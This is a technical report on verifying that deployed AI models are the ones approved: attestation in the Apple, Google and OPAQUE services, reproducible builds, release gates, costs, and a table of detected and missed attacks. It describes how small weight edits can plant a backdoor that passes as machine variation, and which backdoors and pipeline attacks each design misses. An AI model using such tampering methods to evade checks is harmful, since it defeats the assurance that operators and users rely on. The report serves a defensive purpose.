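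In December 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, a widely used Python package for computer vision. The first malicious releases came from the project's own release workflow and carried valid attestations. The attackers uploaded a later batch with a leaked access token, and those releases had no attestations, so investigators could tell the two batches apart. The attestations did not stop the first batch, and they could have stopped the second only for users whose software required an attestation.

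### Apple's service on other companies' hardware

Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle requests too demanding for its phones and computers. The service originally ran only on Apple chips in Apple's data centres. In that design, Apple publishes measurements of its server software in a public log, and a device sends data only to servers whose measurements appear there.

In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that part of the service would run on Google Cloud, using NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors that support TDX. Apple promised to publish all the binaries, provide research tools and give security researchers access to live machines through its bounty programme. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) add in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Apple and Google wrote an open-source version of the software that runs underneath the protected machines.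 Some of the protections described in June were not yet in place, as Apple planned to phase in the full set over the summer.

Two features of the design address attacks like TEE.fail, in which researchers forged reports with a key taken from one Intel processor. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of every Google Cloud machine in the fleet, and it requires the evidence for any component that could leak user data to rest on hardware from at least two independent vendors. An outsider with one stolen Intel key should therefore be unable to forge the required evidence. The protection against Google itself is harder to judge, because Google's Titan security chip is part of the design and Google has physical access to the Intel and NVIDIA hardware. That protection depends largely on which two vendors' hardware provides the evidence for each component.

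Apple's *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026) includes an assurance report by Ernst & Young on the system that provisions the service's servers, for the year to 30 April 2026. Such a report concerns the company's procedures, so a user can't learn from it what a particular server has loaded today.

### Google's service and its audit

Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025. The servers that receive and route requests run in AMD-based TEEs, and the Gemini models run on Google's hardened TPU platform. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (Google, 2025) states that the company publishes digests of the application binaries in a ledger before the binaries handle any traffic.

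Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, report on an audit by the security firm NCC Group, which spent 100 person-days on the system at Google's request. They explain how a phone comes to trust a server:

1. The phone encrypts its request so that only the holder of a particular private key can read it. The matching public key is built into the phone's software.
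2. Google's key store holds the private key and uses it only for a server that presents a valid token.
3. Borg Prime, the program that manages tasks across Google's network, issues the token after checking the server's attestation.

The phone relies on Google to compare the measurements with reference values that Google keeps internal. Cohere's customers can instead run the verifier on their own computers. Anderson and colleagues conclude that Google's design protects users well against a rogue employee, but that Google as a whole could still expose users' data, for instance by having Borg Prime issue a token to a modified server. They consider this unavoidable because Google also designs the chips that process the unencrypted requests.

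The auditors found that outsiders could not yet check the ledger properly. Only Google and auditors with internal access could verify whether someone had compromised a component. The instructions did not explain how to confirm that the signing keys were genuine, so a check using an attacker's keys would have passed. One verification program repeated its input and exited with a success code, much like the early model-signing tool that could approve altered models. Google later told the auditors it had fixed the program. The auditors were also unsure whether some binaries depended on configuration packages that the log did not track. This could be a serious gap for a model server, because changing a setting can alter the answers without changing the binary.

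Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in later releases. Its latest announced change is a persistent memory that follows users across devices, introduced in Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (23 September 2026). *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the memory as still planned. The 2025 design discarded user data at the end of each session, so the 2025 audit does not show whether the new memory is secure.

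### Which services identify their weights

The table compares these two services with two commercial ones that let customers check the evidence.

| Service | Can outsiders inspect the software? | What is public about the measurements? | Does the published design identify the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, on Google Cloud (June 2026) | Yes: Apple promises all binaries and access to live machines | Apple promises the same transparency as in its original service | No |
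| Google (November 2025) | Only auditors whom Google admits | Digests of application binaries | No |
| Cohere | Yes: the image is open source and reproducibly built | Expected values, in a transparency log | No |
| Tinfoil | Yes, for the tool that packages the weights | The root digest of the weights, in the attestation | Yes |

Meta runs a similar service called Private Processing. InfoQ (2025) groups it with Apple's and Google's because it also moves AI work to the cloud and protects it with cryptography and hardware, but that comparison doesn't give enough detail to fill in any of the three columns for Meta.

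Apple and Google probably leave out the weights because their main promise is privacy. A user who wants to know that nobody can read a message needs evidence about the software that handles it, and the choice of model matters less. For someone worried about a substituted or sabotaged model, the weights are the most important omission.

These services show that attestation need not be too cumbersome for ordinary products, but they are weaker evidence that other organisations could deploy it. Google designs its own TPUs, security chips and data centres. Apple controls all of its service's software, even on Google Cloud, and had help from Google and NVIDIA engineers. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports that in November 2026 Google paired its first confidential TPU with AMD processors, which may make such hardware available to more customers.

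Google also combines attestation with a control on builds in a working service. Its machines run only signed and authorised code, under a system that Google compares to SLSA. But neither Google nor Apple describes comparing a model's graph across compiler steps or having an independent builder recompile the model.

*Google DeepMind Seals Gemini Test to Protect Benchmarks* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports a trial of private testing in which Google DeepMind used cryptography to protect both the test questions and the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Schnabl and colleagues designed Attestable Audits for the same purpose, but their design also covers the model that later serves users.

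### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released a proposed standard called the Weight Custody Manifest. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes it as a way for a developer to control a secret model after delivering it to a customer's machines. The manifest identifies the weights and lists the serving software that may unlock them. The developer and a custodian, who runs the key service, both sign it. The weights stay encrypted until a machine proves that it meets the manifest's conditions. A manifest can also refer to the model's OMS signature, which would connect the publisher's record to the decision to release the key.

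The public demonstration runs the key service and the model server as one ordinary Python program, with made-up attestation evidence and a placeholder key. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, reports one run, in which the program released the key when the evidence contained the approved measurement and refused when the measurement differed. The program loaded no model weights and used no protected hardware.

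The standard comes with a suite of 91 test cases, and OPAQUE's software passes all of them. The tests use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic checks on GPU evidence. Siddique calls the suite a self-test, not an independent certification. A team that adopted the standard would still have to test it on the machines it planned to use.

OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and separate AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. It also says two independent builds of its custody software produced identical output across 5,948 files. This reproducibility result does not cover compiled models.

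The standard requires the server to renew its permission regularly, and to stop answering and erase its key if permission lapses. The developer could use this to withdraw a model after discovering a fault. However, Siddique warns that a change of state in a Python program does not prove that the key is gone from memory. He adds that if the approved software has a function for exporting the weights, attestation will not remove it. The customer also has physical possession of the machines, which the interposer attacks require. Pogorelec notes that OPAQUE does not claim to have solved that problem.

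## A pipeline design and its engineering costs

Signing tools, graph comparison, build systems and attested servers all exist separately, but nobody seems to have published a working pipeline that joins them. A team releasing the example 70-billion-parameter model could connect them as a series of eight gates. The team would also have to decide matters the tools do not cover, such as who may approve a new compiler and what happens when a check times out.

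The design assumes that the team compiles the model before release, using saved kernel choices, and ships the machine code. This gives the second builder and the verifier a fixed file to check.

### Gates before release

| Gate | Input | Output | Pass rule | Time limit | Action on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source review and graph export | Model code, template, settings and compiler version | Exported graph and its digest | Two reviewers approve, and the graph matches the trusted design | One working day for review, 15 minutes for export | Return the change to its author |
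| Weight signing | Weights, tokenizer, configuration and template | Signed manifest | The weights match the digests signed after training | 5 minutes | Block the release and investigate |
| IR differencing | Exported graph and the IR after every lowering | Signed result for each lowering | Approved rules explain every difference | 60 minutes | Quarantine the release and send unmatched nodes to a reviewer |
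| Independent rebuild | Weights and the complete build record | Signed report of a match or mismatch | Both builders get the same digest | 60 minutes | Quarantine the release, keep both files and rebuild on a third machine |
| Publication of reference values | Digests of the accepted files and the evidence for them | Signed reference values in a transparency log | Every digest has passing evidence, and two people approve | 15 minutes | Keep the old reference values |

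The time limits are proposals that a team would adjust with experience. An hour should be enough for IR differencing. Scalify needed 1 minute 40 seconds for one comparison of a model this size, so 30 comparisons would take 50 minutes even if run one after another.

The rebuild depends on a complete build record, which publishers rarely provide. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of models in GGUF, a format for compressed models that people run on their own computers. Two contained no usable model file, and none of the other 198 recorded the compiler, processor type and floating-point settings behind the compressed weights, so nobody could rebuild a file from its published record alone.

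Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild files from four repositories that disclosed their other inputs. Using only the published information, they reproduced none of the files in a common four-bit format. After they supplied two missing facts, a compiler setting and, for some models, the precision of each part, seven of eight files matched bit for bit on Intel-compatible processors and five of eight on ARM processors. The compiler setting controls whether a multiplication followed by an addition is rounded once or twice. With two roundings, the output was identical on every machine in their main comparison, and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 0.06 percent.

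The record for the example model therefore needs the digest of the source weights, the rounding recipe, the compiler's digest and settings, the saved kernel choices and the GPU type. If the compression used calibration data, the team should publish the resulting file too, because Liu and Tsai could not recompute theirs exactly.

The match must be exact. Liu and Tsai found that, in a model with 1.1 billion compressed weights, an attacker could make about two million small edits that looked like ordinary variation between machines. They used a few well-chosen edits of this kind to make the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot".

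Rebuilding a random sample of the weights can also miss small changes. GGUF groups weights in blocks of 256, so the example model would have about 273 million blocks. If an attacker altered 1,000 of them, a checker would have to recompute about 820,000 blocks for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. For the same chance of finding a single altered block, the checker would have to recompute 95 percent of the model. Even a full rebuild would not detect weights that an attacker designed to misbehave after honest compression.

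A company that keeps its code private could use an attestable build instead. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes one that publishes a measurement of the finished program and digests of the source code and build settings, but delivers the program only to the company's servers. Outsiders can then link a running program to a particular source digest, but they still need someone they trust to inspect the source.

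### Gates at deployment and in service

| Gate | Input | Output | Pass rule | Time limit | Action on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check at deployment | Package, signature and bill of materials | Permission to start the server | The expected signer signed the current version, and the package has no unsigned files | 5 minutes | Refuse to start the server |
| Attestation before key release | New reports from the CPU and GPUs | Key to the encrypted weights | The measurements match current reference values, and the machine is on the approved list | 5 minutes | Withhold the key and isolate the machine |
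| Checks in service | Sampled requests with their answers, and new attestation reports | Daily result for each server | Recomputed answers agree within the tolerance, and the measurements still match | 24 hours | Take the server out of service and preserve its records |

*AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes an existing deployment check that teams can copy for Kubernetes, a common system for running containers on many machines. The cluster loads a model only if it comes from an internal registry, is referenced by digest, and has both the operator's signature and a signed bill of materials that lists a permitted licence. The cluster refused one correctly signed model because the site did not allow its licence, GPL version 3.

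Mikhalev tests these rules on every change and daily. Each run submits seven prepared workloads, one of which the cluster must admit. The other six each break a rule, and the test passes only if that rule causes the refusal. Without this condition, a broken signature check could go unnoticed when an unsigned model comes from the wrong registry, because the registry rule would refuse the model anyway. A team could test the other gates similarly, with an altered configuration file for the signature check and an extra branch for IR differencing.

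Checks on the model while it is in service are the least developed part of the design. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) points out that systems for authenticating models assume the machine then computes correctly. It presents EVOLVE, which proves that a particular operation ran and produced a particular output, but support for language models is future work. For now, the team would have to check a sample of answers by recomputing them.

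### The release decision

The program that decides whether to release a model should rely only on the policy and the signed evidence. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (Mukhopadhyay and Nalla, 2026) separates this program from the planner, which chooses the checks to run after each change. A fault in the planner can then cause extra work or a delay, but it can't cause the release of a model that lacks required evidence. The rule below combines the paper's conditions with the three outcomes that Tan and colleagues propose: release, quarantine and block.

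```
decide(release, evidence, policy, now):
    if release.policy != digest(policy):               return QUARANTINE
    for check in policy.required_checks(release):
        r = evidence.find(check)
        if r is missing:                               return QUARANTINE
        if r.signer not in policy.signers(check):      return BLOCK
        if signature of r is invalid:                  return BLOCK
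        if r.rules != digest(policy.rules(check)):     return QUARANTINE
        if r.deployment != release.deployment:         return QUARANTINE
        if r.inputs != release.digests(check):         return QUARANTINE
        if now > r.time + policy.max_age(check):       return QUARANTINE
        if r.result != PASS:                           return policy.on_failure(check)
    return RELEASE
```

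Mukhopadhyay and Nalla tested a gate of this kind against nine faults and manipulations, such as an edited result, evidence from another deployment, and a test result that the model's own team had signed. A gate that allowed release whenever all scheduled jobs had passed stopped one of the nine. A gate that verified signatures without checking who had signed or for which files stopped three. The full gate stopped eight, and checking nine records usually took less than half a millisecond.

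The ninth case involved an unlisted input. If a check depends on a file that its record omits, the file can change and the old result will still look valid. To see how often this happens, the researchers replayed 38,083 changes in 714 public machine-learning pipelines, which rerun a step only when one of its listed inputs changes. This avoided 83.4 percent of the work, but in 3.3 percent of changes, at least one reused result came from a step whose code or settings had changed.

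One of the pipelines estimates house values for tax assessment in Cook County, Illinois. A programmer corrected one line in the script that measures whether the assessments are uniform and fair. The pipeline did not list that script as an input, so it would have kept the old measurements. When Mukhopadhyay and Nalla automatically added all imported code to the pipelines' input lists, the share of changes with an outdated result fell to 0.4 percent, and the pipelines reran 18.4 percent of steps instead of 16.6 percent.

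Many inputs to a compiled model are easy to leave off its input list, such as the driver version, an environment variable or the kernel cache. A rebuild costs about $8, so the team should rebuild the model every time rather than reuse an earlier build. Reusing results saves more on long evaluations, but evaluation steps also had the highest share of outdated results in the study, so their input lists need the most care.

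### A compiler upgrade that changes thousands of nodes

Suppose a new compiler version changes 60 nodes in each of the model's 80 layers, or 4,800 in total. Nobody can review that many differences carefully. But if the layers have the same structure, there are only 60 distinct changes, and perhaps 12 rewrite rules explain them all. If nine of those rules are already on the approved list, people have three left to examine. The team could then proceed as follows:

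1. Compile the same weights with the old and new compilers, and change nothing else.
2. Compare the new compiler's IRs with the exported graph. A comparison with the old compiler's output would show fewer differences, but it would carry any earlier mistake into the new baseline.
3. Have a compiler engineer write a rule for each unexplained change and prove it where possible, for example with TensorRight.
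4. Have a security reviewer from another team approve or reject each rule.
5. Run numerical tests and the usual safety evaluations, because the proofs assume exact arithmetic.
6. Record the compiler's digest, its list of steps and the approved rules as the new baseline, which both the engineer and the reviewer sign.
7. Start one server with the new version, then the rest. The old and new reference values are both valid until the change is complete.

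The manager responsible for the release date should not be one of the two signers, since that person has the strongest reason to accept a doubtful rule.

Earlier evidence can remain usable under the new baseline because, in Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's design, each result refers only to the rules for its own check. New rewrite rules invalidate old graph comparisons, but other results stay valid if their inputs have not changed. A release already under way has to adopt the new policy before it can continue.

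### False alarms

Ten builds every working day make 2,600 a year. If 5 percent raise a false alarm, reviewers will see 130 a year, or one every other working day. At two hours each, that is 260 hours a year. Real attacks would be far rarer, so reviewers might soon assume that every alarm is false. Practitioners already have this problem with ordinary security scanners. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar et al., 2026) reports on a meeting where ten practitioners from eight companies described too many alerts and scanners that contradict each other.

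The team can limit the damage by restricting how reviewers close an alarm. Reviewers may fix the compiler, fix the comparison tool, or add a rule through the approval process for upgrades. If none of these is possible in time, two people can sign a 30-day exception for one pattern in one compiler version. Nobody may exempt a whole lowering, because an attacker could then hide a branch in it.

When two builds differ, a third build often helps locate the cause. If it matches one of the first two, the team can start by checking the machine that produced the other file. If all three differ, the cause is more likely a missing entry in the build record.

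The 5 percent is an assumption, because nobody has published a false-alarm rate for IR differencing in a release pipeline.

### Emergency rollback

A team rolls back to an earlier release when the current one is faulty. An attacker may want to make servers do the same if the earlier release has a known weakness. Version numbers in The Update Framework let servers distinguish the two cases. Suppose version 41 of the signed file list names release A, and version 42 names release B. If B is faulty, the team signs version 43, which names A again. Servers accept 43 because it is higher than 42, and they reject an attacker's old copy of 41.

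The team also restores A's reference values and withdraws B's, so the key service stops giving keys to machines that run B. A has already passed the graph comparison and the rebuild, so the team doesn't need to repeat them. The signature check and attestation still run, and their time limits add up to ten minutes.

Falling back to A works only with some preparation. A's evidence may expire while B is in service, and the gate would then block A when the team needs it. The team should therefore repeat A's checks every week while A is the fallback. It also has to keep A's compiled code, server software and template, since the weights alone would not recreate the release. If A's driver has since become unsafe, the team needs a package that combines A's model with a current driver and has already passed every gate.

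An emergency fix is harder than a rollback because it is a new release with no evidence yet. Two senior people could approve it for service while the rebuild and graph comparison continue. Their approval would lapse after 24 hours unless both checks passed, and a public log entry would show that the release was incomplete.

### Attacks on the pipeline itself

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla assume that nobody has stolen the signing keys, that the programs running the checks report honestly, and that nobody can tamper with the gate or its policy. An attacker would try to break one of these assumptions. The list of approved rewrite rules is an especially good target because one false rule that removes a certain kind of branch would hide that kind of branch in every later build.

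The policy and the rules should therefore be in a repository that the model's developers cannot change alone, and the gate should run on a different platform from the compiler. The second builder needs its own cloud account, because an attacker who stole a shared account could make both builds match.

The participants in the meeting that Rahman and colleagues describe suggested several more protections:

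- Pin each third-party pipeline step to an exact version, because its author could otherwise change it at any time.
- Cut off the network after the dependencies have arrived, so that a malicious build script cannot fetch more code or send out keys.
- Treat the build machine's own disk image as a dependency. Participants did not always know which tools GitHub's images contained or when GitHub updated them.
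- Have the registry confirm which job built a file before accepting it.

An attacker can also exploit the exceptions. They might cause a stream of harmless mismatches to persuade reviewers to approve a harmful one, or disrupt the current release to push the team into using the emergency route. Someone who did not approve the emergency release should therefore review it each time that route is used, and a second emergency release within a week should need approval from outside the team.

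### Hardware costs

Hashing 140 GB at an assumed 2 GB per second takes 70 seconds. If the team updates 100 serving GPUs every week and all the GPUs wait for this check, the team loses about 101 GPU-hours a year, which costs around $300.

Rebuilding costs more. At $3 per GPU-hour, a 20-minute rebuild on eight GPUs costs $8, or $20,800 for 2,600 builds a year. The largest hardware cost is usually lost speed. One hundred GPUs running all year cost $2.63 million at the same price, so each 1 percent of lost capacity costs about $26,000. The $3 price is close to recent H100 rates but far too low for newer processors. The table's November prices come from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), and its October prices come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

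| GPU and price measure | Price per GPU-hour | 2,600 rebuilds | 100 GPUs for a year | Each 1% of lost capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, assumed fall in price | $2.00 | $13,900 | $1.75 million | $17,500 |
| H100, transactions, October | $2.74 | $19,000 | $2.40 million | $24,000 |
| H100, implied price, November | $2.95 | $20,500 | $2.58 million | $25,800 |
| H100, median advertised price, October | $3.53 | $24,500 | $3.09 million | $30,900 |
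| H200, implied price, November | $6.88 | $47,700 | $6.03 million | $60,300 |
| B200, implied price, November | $9.52 | $66,000 | $8.34 million | $83,400 |
| B300, implied price, November | $10.85 | $75,200 | $9.50 million | $95,000 |

Every row uses the same number of GPUs and the same rebuild time, but a newer GPU does more work per hour, so the table does not show which processor is cheapest for a given amount of work.

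These prices change quickly. The H200's implied price rose 14.7 percent in one week of November. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that GPU rental prices rose this year while the price of AI output fell steeply. A slowdown therefore costs operators more than before, while each token earns them less. That may change, since The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply in recent weeks.

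In one set of measurements, protected H100s lost up to 8 percent of their speed. A server with that loss would need 8.7 percent more GPUs (1/0.92) to handle the same load. For a fleet of 100 H100s at $2.95 an hour each, the extra GPUs would cost about $225,000 a year. The slower of two models in another H100 test would need 21 percent more GPUs, which would cost about $550,000 a year. Batch-invariant kernels, which make recomputed answers match exactly, would add about $880,000 a year at SGLang's average slowdown, so the design allows a tolerance when it checks answers instead of requiring an exact match.

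The $20,500 for rebuilds assumes that the second builder is billed only for the minutes it uses. If it needs an eight-GPU machine rented all year, the cost rises to $207,000, and the machine sits idle 90 percent of the time. Keeping a spare server with four H100s ready for a rollback costs another $103,000. Storing 52 full releases and 1 GB of evidence per build would cost only about $2,400 a year, assuming a price of two cents per GB each month.

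### Staff, suppliers and slower releases

Staff time is probably the largest cost and the hardest to estimate. Reports from reproducible-build projects give success rates and durations, such as Debian's 12 years, but not hours worked. Hugenroth and colleagues call the expense considerable and mention that Debian introduced bounties to get outside developers to help. Practitioners in Rahman and colleagues' report said that many teams want reproducible builds but few manage to use them consistently. They also said that handling the volume of build records and regularly replacing keys are continuing work.

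Signing seems to take much less effort. In CoSAI's guidance, NVIDIA describes adding model signing as "seamless", although NVIDIA helped write the standard and doesn't report the hours it took either. Nobody has described running IR differencing in a release pipeline, so any staffing figure for it is a guess.

Dependence on suppliers also adds costs that nobody has measured. CoSAI notes that Amazon's signing service is tied to Amazon's other products, which may limit a customer's options and raise costs. A team that moves its attested servers to another type of processor needs new reference values, new kernel choices and probably new verification software. Until it has them, it must keep using its current type of GPU, whatever the price.

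The gates also slow down each release. If compilation takes 20 minutes and the rebuild and graph comparison run in parallel, the automatic steps take just over two hours when each one reaches its time limit. Human review can add a day, and a compiler upgrade with new rules may take much longer. The team can calculate how much money it loses by delaying a speed improvement, but there are no published figures for the cost of delaying a safety fix.

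### Three versions

The minimal version consists of source review, weight signing and the signature check at deployment, without automatic graph comparison. The middle version adds IR differencing, the rebuild, published reference values and a daily recomputation of 500 answers. The full version also runs the servers in protected hardware and releases keys only after attestation. The estimates below are for 100 H100s at $2.95 per GPU-hour and engineers who cost $250,000 a year each.

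| Annual cost | Minimal | Middle | Full | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers: 0.25, 2 and 4 | $62,500 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 | Assumed |
| Hashing at each update | $300 | $300 | $300 | Reported price; assumed speed and 52 updates |
| Storage | $1,750 | $2,370 | $2,370 | Assumed |
| Graph comparison | None | $2,200 | $2,200 | Scalify's measured time; assumed 30 comparisons per build and $1 per machine-hour |
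| Rebuilds | None | $20,500 | $20,500 | Reported price; assumed duration and number |
| Recomputed answers | None | $730 | $730 | Estimated at $2 a day |
| Spare server for rollback | None | $103,000 | $103,000 | Reported price; assumed size |
| Slowdown from protected hardware | None | None | $225,000 | Measured loss of 8%; reported price |
| Total | $65,000 | $629,000 | $1.35 million | |

The staff estimates affect the totals more than GPU prices do. Doubling the number of engineers would add $1 million to the full version, while using the highest reported H100 price instead of the lowest would add about $93,000. The totals exclude the costs of initial development, delays and any later change of supplier.

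| Attack or fault | Minimal | Middle | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone alters a file between signing and the deployment check | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Someone adds a branch to the source graph | Only if a reviewer notices | Detected by comparison with a trusted design | Same as middle |
| An attacker controls one build machine | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| The compiler's official source contains a backdoor | Missed | Detected if the branch appears in a compared IR | Same as middle |
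| An intruder replaces the model after the deployment check | Missed | Only if a sampled answer changes | Detected |
| The operator secretly serves another model | Missed | Only if an outsider recomputes the answers | Detected unless the operator forges the reports |
| Someone changes weights in memory | Missed | Only if a sampled answer changes | Same as middle, unless the server measures its memory again |
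| An honest compiler's rounding activates a backdoor | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| The trained weights already contain a backdoor | Missed | Missed | Missed |

For an operator with 100 GPUs, the middle version adds 24 percent to hardware costs and the full version adds 52 percent. With 1,000 GPUs and the same staff, those figures fall to about 2 percent and 13 percent. Most of the middle version's costs are fixed, but the cost of the slowdown from protected hardware rises with each added server.

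A small team can add parts of the pipeline one at a time. The rebuild is probably the best first addition to the minimal version, because it detects a compromised build machine for about $20,500 a year in GPU time, provided the saved kernel choices make the compiler's output repeatable. IR differencing uses much less computing time but needs people who understand the compiler well enough to judge its rules. The full version makes most sense for an operator whose customers or regulator want evidence about the running server, and who can show that someone else controls physical access to it.
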